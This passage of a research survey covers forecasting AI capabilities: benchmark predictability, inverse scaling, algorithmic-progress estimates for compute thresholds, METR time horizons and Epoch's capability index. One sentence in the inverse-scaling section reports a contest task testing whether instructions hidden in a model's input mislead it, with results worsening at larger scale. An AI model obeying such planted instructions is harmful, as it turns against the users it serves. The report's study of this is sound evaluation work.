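A later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), offers a reason why smoother scoring rules may not be enough. It traces the calculation of multiple-choice scores step by step for five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability the model gives the correct answer among everything it could write next. It then keeps only the probabilities of the listed options and rescales them to add up to one. Finally, it marks the model right if the correct option has the highest probability.

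For each question, the researchers measured how closely the result of each stage correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the rescaling, the correlation was that high for only 40%. Accuracy correlated even less with compute, and using the Brier score restored little or none of the correlation.

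Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from loss because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 10% and the most tempting wrong answer 5%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The loss on the correct answer falls from 2.30 to 1.61, but the larger model gets the question wrong. Predicting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues think such forecasts might be possible, since the two kinds of probability tend to change together. Their explanation of why scores are hard to predict is convincing for multiple-choice tests, but it does not apply directly to tests in which a model writes a program or carries out a long task, because those have no fixed list of wrong answers.

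### When larger models do worse

On some tasks, scores fall as models scale up. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report on a contest to find such tasks. They tested the entries on models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP and awarded prizes to 11 of the 99. Most of the winning tasks are easy for people. In one, the model must repeat a sentence that contains a spelling mistake, and larger models are more likely to correct it. In another, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking. In all the examples it sees first, good bets win and bad bets lose, so larger models learn to judge by the outcome, which gives the wrong answer to the final question.

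McKenzie and colleagues identify four likely causes: a preference for memorised text over instructions, imitation of bad patterns in the training data, an easier task that distracts from the real one, and examples that are correct but misleading. Contestants were looking for failures, so the contest shows that such tasks exist but not that they are common. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of how common they are in ordinary benchmarks. In comparisons of models with up to 405 billion parameters, larger models did worse than smaller ones on 3.9% to 11.3% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Selecting individual problems after seeing the results will include some on which larger models did worse by chance.

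Many of the falling trends did not last. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 winning tasks on PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As the models grew, scores fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. OpenAI later found that GPT-4 also reversed the decline on Hindsight Neglect.

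Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, medium-sized models do the distracting task, and large models ignore it and do the real one. They did not test this explanation, but they found that the direction of a trend depends on the prompt. After they added a single solved example, the trends on the four remaining tasks became flat or U-shaped. On several tasks where scores recovered, though, the largest model still scored no better than the smallest.

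Improving trends can also reverse. One contest task tests whether instructions hidden in a model's input can mislead it, a common way of attacking AI systems. Performance on this task first improved with scale and then deteriorated. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models become less accurate as they use more computation when answering.

### Forecasting scores directly

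Some forecasts skip the loss and predict scores from compute. Alongside its prediction of GPT-4's loss, OpenAI predicted how well the model would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It recorded the predictions before training ended. Its formula was

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C⁻ᵏ

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. Averaging the logarithm gives credit for small improvements on hard problems, much as counting correct digits does in arithmetic.

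OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reports that the predictions for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, and that GPT-4 scored lower than predicted on the easiest group.

The method had to leave out any problem that one of the models in the fit never solved, even after many attempts, because nobody can estimate a pass rate from a model that never passes. It could therefore predict how much better GPT-4 would be at things smaller models could occasionally do, but not whether GPT-4 could do things they never managed. Safety assessments often concern abilities of the second kind.

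*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a later paper from Apple, applies nearly the same formula to twelve benchmarks. It rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero, then models the accuracy Q as −log Q = A / C^α, where C is training compute. If a model scores 50% and α is 0.2, ten times the compute should bring it to about 65%. The researchers fitted the formula to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on the larger runs described earlier. In their comparison of methods, the direct formula missed by 1.5 percentage points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. On one benchmark, a two-step curve fitted the smaller models more closely than one of the direct formulas did but predicted the larger ones less well.

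The averages hide large differences between tests. The direct formula's error was half a point on SciQ, a science test, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The researchers also dropped runs that scored less than five points above guessing, because their results were too noisy. Like OpenAI, they could forecast an ability only after it had begun to show, and they report that forecasts become reliable only above a level of compute that differs from task to task. Results also depended on the training data, as models trained on C4 alone followed the formula on general questions but stayed at chance in mathematics and programming. All the results come from pretrained models, before any reinforcement learning.

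*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a small neural network instead of an assumed formula. The network learned from 9,504 curves of accuracy over time, taken from 144 training runs. Given the first fifth of a new run, it predicts the scores for the rest. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the logistic curves. It also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 78% of the time, which is much closer to the intended rate than the ranges from many formulas.

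The predictor was trained on runs of models with 90 million to one billion parameters, and it was still the most accurate method on unfamiliar models with up to 12 billion. The logistic curves' errors were about four times as large on those models as on new runs of familiar ones. But the predictor needs data from a run that is already under way, and it can forecast only up to five times the compute used so far. It can help a developer decide whether to continue training, but a regulator can't use it to assess a model before training starts.

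Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best scores that models built with a given amount of pretraining compute reach after all further training. This is easier than predicting each model's score. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a curve that should lie above 98% of models' scores. They fitted it to models from one period and checked it against those released in the next, usually about three months later.

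On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is encouraging, but it only counts how many models scored above the curve and doesn't measure how far off a predicted score was. The test also excluded models whose compute fell outside the earlier models' range, so it extended the curve to later models but not to greater compute.

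Mathematics was the main exception, because later models kept scoring above the curve. Zhang and colleagues also estimated that the best attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose between the earliest and latest releases in their data, from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 3% to 94% on a set of difficult competition problems. Some of the increase may come from longer training, since the comparison holds only model size fixed.

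## Algorithmic progress: how fast the compute needed for a capability falls

Curves fitted to training runs usually hold the training method fixed, but developers keep finding better model designs, training settings and text, so the same compute produces a more capable model each year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually measure it as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If that compute falls by a factor g every year, a capability that needs compute F₀ today will need F₀ / gᵗ after t years.

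A rule tied to a fixed amount of compute goes out of date as developers learn to get the same ability with less compute, and how quickly this happens depends on g. Most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Kaplan.

### Estimating the yearly gain

It is hard to measure g because developers tend to improve their methods and spend more compute at the same time, so a new model's lead could come from either. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They gave each model a single capability score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks, and assumed that

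score = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute raises the score, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but shared a recipe. They had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score. They then worked out b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The yearly gain in efficiency follows:

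g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 1 to 50. LLaMA and LLaMA 2 give central estimates of 5 and 4, but LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. Its scores rose more slowly with compute, so the method attributes more of the industry's progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 differs and trust its estimate less, but they had no strong reason to leave it out.

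Other methods gave different estimates. Estimating k from all models with known compute, instead of from single families, gave a gain of 2.7 times a year, though this method tends to attribute to compute some of the gains from better algorithms. A regression on both compute and release date gave 20 times a year. A direct search for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute gave yearly gains of 2 to 400 times, depending on the level of capability, with a median of about 10. Such comparisons can be very misleading over short periods. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which would compound to a gain of more than 200 million times over a year.

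The older standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 results on text prediction from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall per year. An early version gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The conference version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which means that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 1.5 and 64 per year.

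Two other well-known figures are close to 2.8. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about 3 times a year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 in 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists all three together. Their agreement is only weak confirmation, though, because *The Price of Progress* bases its estimate on the falling price of running models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and the cost of training could fall at quite a different rate.

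### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

If the compute needed for a capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The requirement would fall tenfold in about 15 months.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates a lower rate from records in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Contestants all use the same text, and the main contest allows about 124 million parameters. Comparing the records with the original GPT-2 of 2019 suggests a gain of 1.6 times a year, or 2.2 times with a rough allowance for better data.

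*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much higher rate. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and uses an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, it fits a line through every model that reached the score with less compute than any before it. The median of the resulting rates is 16× per year, and a weighted average gives the 60× in the title.

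| Yearly gain | Source | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Speedrun records | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 59 months |
| 2.8× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 27 months |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 16× | Catch-up estimate, median | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 months |

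After two years, the compute requirements in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 100. At the lowest rate of progress, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would still be roughly right after two years without revision. At the highest rate, a developer could by then match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with less than a hundredth of the compute.

The catch-up estimate is close to what a regulator needs to know, which is how soon developers below the threshold can do what only those above it could do before. Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because latecomers know the ability is achievable and can train on the outputs of the first model to have it (distillation). Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate. Including them, along with a fourth model family, gave a gain of about 5 times a year, so distillation doesn't explain the gap between 6 and 16.

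Some of the gap probably comes from the catch-up method. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic pointed out that newer models are more likely to be tuned to popular benchmarks and to have seen the test questions. Many also reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. The critic also suspected that the result depended on two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. A rerun without them left the median at 16 but lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44. The rates for individual scores ranged from 2 to about 30,000, so the method cannot determine a single rate. The post's forecast for the following year was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

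### Gains that grow with scale

Training compute for frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If algorithmic efficiency also improved sixfold a year, effective compute would grow thirtyfold a year. This estimate and the table above both assume that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues made that assumption in 2025 because they had too little data to test it.

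There is good reason to doubt that a new method's compute advantage over an old one is the same at every scale. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls with compute C as C^(−p) for the old method and C^(−q) for the new one. Define the advantage as the old method's compute for a given loss divided by the new method's. It is then proportional to C^(q/p − 1), where C is the new method's compute. If p and q are equal, the advantage is constant. If q is 25% larger than p, every thousandfold increase in the new method's compute makes the advantage about 5.6 times as large.

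In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with older and newer methods to test whether the compute saved depends on scale. The saving grew with scale when transformers replaced LSTMs, the networks that language models commonly used before. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the compute of notable models in 2017 gave a factor of 77. Most later changes to the transformer, such as new activation functions and normalisation, saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested. The changes also saved less together than their separate gains implied. Multiplying those gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs, predicted a total factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9.

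The researchers then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023:

| Change | Reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, scaled by Kaplan's 2020 recipe | 352× |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| Changes with the same benefit at every scale | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The first two rows, where the benefit depends on scale, account for 88% of the total gain in logarithmic terms. The total is a factor of 2.1 a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8 in the 2024 estimate. For models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be only 20-fold, or a factor of about 1.3 a year.

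These figures extrapolate far beyond the scaling experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training it would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 100,000 times less than the scale of the table. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact factors are sensitive to that difference. Few researchers have tuned LSTMs at large scale, so better settings might also narrow the gap.

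The share that depends on scale could also be larger than 88%. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies, one that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute.

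If gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with more compute each year but no new ideas. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, because their advantage over the transformer stays at twofold. A yearly rate therefore means little without a stated baseline and amount of compute.

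How much this inflates estimates in practice depends on how they are made. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the efficiency gain appears to be 3.3-fold. But if the company tries the 2026 methods at the old scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result. That is a 2.5-fold gain, and the extra compute used in 2026 accounts for the difference between the two estimates.

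Davidson guesses that companies compare new methods with recent ones, in which case the inflation is modest. It would be much larger if they compared methods across a thousandfold increase in compute. Davidson wants to know whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware, and asks companies to publish the data needed to tell. The same data would help regulators, because a developer who stays below a compute threshold gets only the gains available at that scale.

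This difference affects the threshold calculation. Suppose next year's methods have a sixfold advantage in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the advantage shrinks in smaller runs at the rate in the example above, by a factor of 5.6 for every thousandfold reduction in compute. Matching a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP would then take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 4.2-fold reduction. If the advantage were sixfold at every scale, it would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

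Forethought draws a similar conclusion about proposals to cap the size of training runs. It argues that a hard cap would hold up better than estimates based on a constant rate of algorithmic progress imply, because the cap would also hold back algorithmic gains that need more compute. If training runs keep growing, trying to slow algorithmic research would be less effective, because large runs make useful methods easier to spot. Both conclusions assume that future improvements will resemble past ones. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also works better at larger scale, but nobody has measured a clean curve for it.

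### Gains from better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which may matter more than model design. To compare the two, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Models trained on different text can't be fairly compared by loss, so Patel and Han used scores on ten relatively easy benchmarks, which made the results noisier.

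At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model design by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, and if their gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9 times a year. This rate is well below the sixfold estimate, but it applies to much smaller models and leaves out reinforcement learning.

Patel and Han doubt that the data result carries over to large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text. A large one may be able to learn from the useful parts of a mixed collection without much harm from the rest. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer training a large model would have to repeat it many times, which can do more harm than including lower-quality text. The problem is worse for commercial models because they need so much text.

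If they are right, gains from better data shrink with scale, while gains from the transformer grow. Data improvements would then help most in small training runs, far below the usual thresholds, and a cap on compute would do little to limit them. A single rate that combines both kinds of progress could be too high for some model sizes and too low for others.

They also caution against concluding that model design mattered less. Many design changes made large training runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits. This benefit barely shows up in an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP, because small runs rarely have these problems.

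### Whether past rates will continue

Progress also comes in jumps. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost more to run. A yearly average spreads such a jump over the whole period and can't be used to predict when the next one will come.

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI research had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half after accounting for growth in the compute used for experiments. Under either estimate, the efficiency gains of earlier years may underestimate those of the next few. Tadepalli argues that the larger role for experiments strengthens the case for limiting research compute, which a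 threshold on individual training runs largely does not restrict.

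## Trends over time: time horizons and capability indices

Estimates of algorithmic progress try to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training budgets. Many forecasters skip this step and plot what the best models can do against release date, then extend the line. This requires no knowledge of how developers trained the models.

A trend line needs a measure that works for many years, and ordinary benchmarks saturate too quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) tracks scores on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so there is almost no room left to improve. Researchers can write a harder exam, but there is no obvious way to convert scores on one exam into scores on the other.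 Time horizons and capability indices both try to put easy and hard tests on a single scale.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures AI systems by the length of task they can complete, counted in the time the task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out the shell script from a list of four files, takes a person about three seconds. Another, writing a script to convert data from one format to another, takes about an hour, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours.

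METR first times people on the tasks. For the original paper, it used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If too few people succeed, an expert estimates the length. The participants know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

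Each AI then attempts every task several times, and a program scores the attempts. METR fits a logistic curve to that AI's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time), and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that value, an AI with a one-hour 50% horizon would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

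The same formula gives a horizon of 17 seconds for a 99% success rate, but the data cannot support that figure. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, estimated in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost none of them faulty.

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In the March 2025 paper, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 on. Extending the line gave a horizon of 167 hours, one month of full-time work, between late 2028 and early 2031.

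The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, though people often take it for the time an AI can work unattended. An AI that succeeds at a task is usually several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate averages over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third and always failed another third.

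### A faster trend on a revised set of tasks

In January, METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. It re-estimated 14 models and compared the doubling times:

| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

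The first row is a weak test of the revision because METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the second row, the doubling time fell from 5.4 to 4.3 months, mainly because of the new tasks. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones.

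The choice of starting year affects the estimate even more. On the same revised tasks, fitting the trend only to models since 2024 gives a doubling time less than half as long as fitting it to models since 2019.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, shows what this means for a forecast. METR first estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A 167-hour month is about 35 times as long as the central estimate, or 5.1 doublings away. The wait depends on both the starting point and the doubling time:

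| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 7 months each | Wait at 4.3 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 49 min | 6.5 | 46 months | 28 months |
| 4 h 49 min | 5.1 | 36 months | 22 months |
| 20 h 25 min | 3.0 | 21 months | 13 months |

These waits put the month-long horizon anywhere from the end of 2026 to the autumn of 2029. Uncertainty about one model's horizon affects the date at least as much as the choice between the two rates. Time Horizon 1.1 reduced that uncertainty, estimating Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval that runs from 3.8 to 5.9 doublings short of a month. But it also reported a rate faster than either of these, a doubling every 89 days, which makes the wait from the new central estimate under 15 months.

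A forecaster can reduce the error in the starting point by using the fitted line instead of a single model's result. Kwa considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than any model's exact horizon, and sees little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### When models reach the longest tasks

When an ordinary benchmark saturates, scores bunch together near the maximum, but when a time horizon saturates, the interval around it widens because the model fails too few of the long tasks to show where its limit is. Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress at the 4.3-month doubling time. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the model's estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to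 8 or 20 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its results, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

With so few failures on long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, so even results on the easiest tasks can change it. Alexander Barry, who examined the method for METR in March 2026, tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The real model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit such failures only by declining more gradually, which makes it cross 50% at a longer task length.

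An error in METR's fitting program had a similar effect. A penalty in the program made all the curves slightly too shallow, which raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. METR removed the penalty in March 2026, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. Barry then tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent estimates by up to 35%, still within the published intervals.

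The human times are also uncertain. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Barry calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to have had their lengths overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, although Barry could not rule out a much smaller or larger effect.

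Adding longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks away from their jobs to attempt one.

The growth rate is much less sensitive to these problems than the individual horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in every horizon equals about 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast date by five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.

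An error that grows with task length would change the slope, just as the flaws in Kaplan's small training runs changed the exponent. For example, more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. Kwa passes on a related worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for the untimed long tasks are all too high or all too low.

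### Exponential growth or something faster

METR compared three kinds of curve on models released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejected a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because growth has not visibly slowed. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data could produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

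That comparison ruled out one kind of faster-than-exponential growth over the period it covered. A mild acceleration is much harder to rule out. Suppose the time horizon starts at five hours and the first doubling takes 4.3 months. In one case every later doubling also takes 4.3 months, and in the other each takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Time elapsed | Constant doubling time | Doubling time shrinking by 10% |
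|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 35 hours | 43 hours |
| 24 months | 240 hours | 1,080 hours |
| 36 months | 1,700 hours | 770,000 hours |

After a year the two curves differ by 24%. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so a forecaster with a year of new models could not reliably tell which curve applied. After three years the curves differ by a factor of more than 400, and at 43 months the accelerating one reaches infinity.

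There is a reasonable argument that growth in time horizons must accelerate at some point. An AI that could do anything people can do would have no limit on the length of its tasks, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, allows for this in its forecasting model with a parameter that sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. According to Kwa, changing that parameter can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating it.

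A related measure suggests how quickly a trend can break. Some researchers estimate time horizons for tasks that a model must do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that these horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is probably already at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough, ranging from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra has nearly saturated these tasks too.

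### Benchmark tasks and real work

Time horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at interpreting what was on the screen. A five-hour horizon in software would then correspond to 3 to 8 minutes of visual computer use. However, METR found similar exponential trends across several fields. If horizons for software and visual computer use double at the same pace, visual computer use would reach a given horizon about two to four years after software.

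On some tasks, the time a human needs is a poor predictor of whether an AI will succeed. Kwa mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. Price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, and Kwa doesn't know why it failed to predict success.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the horizons are of little use for judging work inside AI companies. Naam converted models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index into 80% time horizons and compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend imply.

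Part of the gap in levels may reflect whose working time is counted. Kwa and colleagues tested AI on repairs to METR's own software, which took outside contractors 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If a company counts the time its experienced staff would need, the same AI will have a much shorter horizon than on METR's scale. Naam also lists critics' objections, including that the index may be a poor basis for the conversion and that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible.

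The slower growth is the more serious challenge to the forecasts, though the evidence covers only about four months at one company. Kwa and colleagues had checked whether progress was slower on "messier" tasks, such as those with a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on these tasks but improved at a similar pace. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically, and Kwa points out that developers can use any such task for reinforcement learning. Scores on benchmark tasks could therefore improve faster than performance on work that no program can grade.

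### What a doubling is worth

Even within software, one doubling of the time horizon may represent more progress than another. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to the data, shared by all the AIs, and their estimates predicted success on unseen groups of tasks better than the standard method did.

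Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the best models' horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, which covers most of the range where difficulty hardly rose. Some of the growth in those years may have been easier to achieve than it looks on the chart.

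Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into hours. After a simple rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the improved horizons were. METR's trend may therefore track general ability on its tasks better than it tracks hours of human work. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in the data, but they see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising with task length in the same way beyond 30 hours, the range that a forecast of month-long tasks depends on.

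### Joining benchmarks into one index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, gives up human time as the unit and combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model. It is based on the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A program fits the values for all the models and benchmarks at once, to match the known scores as closely as possible.

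Scores from models tested on more than one benchmark put those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose α is 1 and model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one. Its capability is 1 above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 2 below that of the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 3 units more difficult. If model B was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50%, its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which is 2 above model A's capability. The formula also predicts that B would score 95% on the easy benchmark.

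Adding harder benchmarks extends the scale upwards, provided that some models have informative scores on both old and new tests. Scores near the maximum give little information about capability. In the example, going from 99% to 99.5% adds 0.7 to a model's capability, as much as going from 50% to 67%, but a couple of faulty questions could easily account for the half-point gain. An index therefore also needs a steady supply of new benchmarks.

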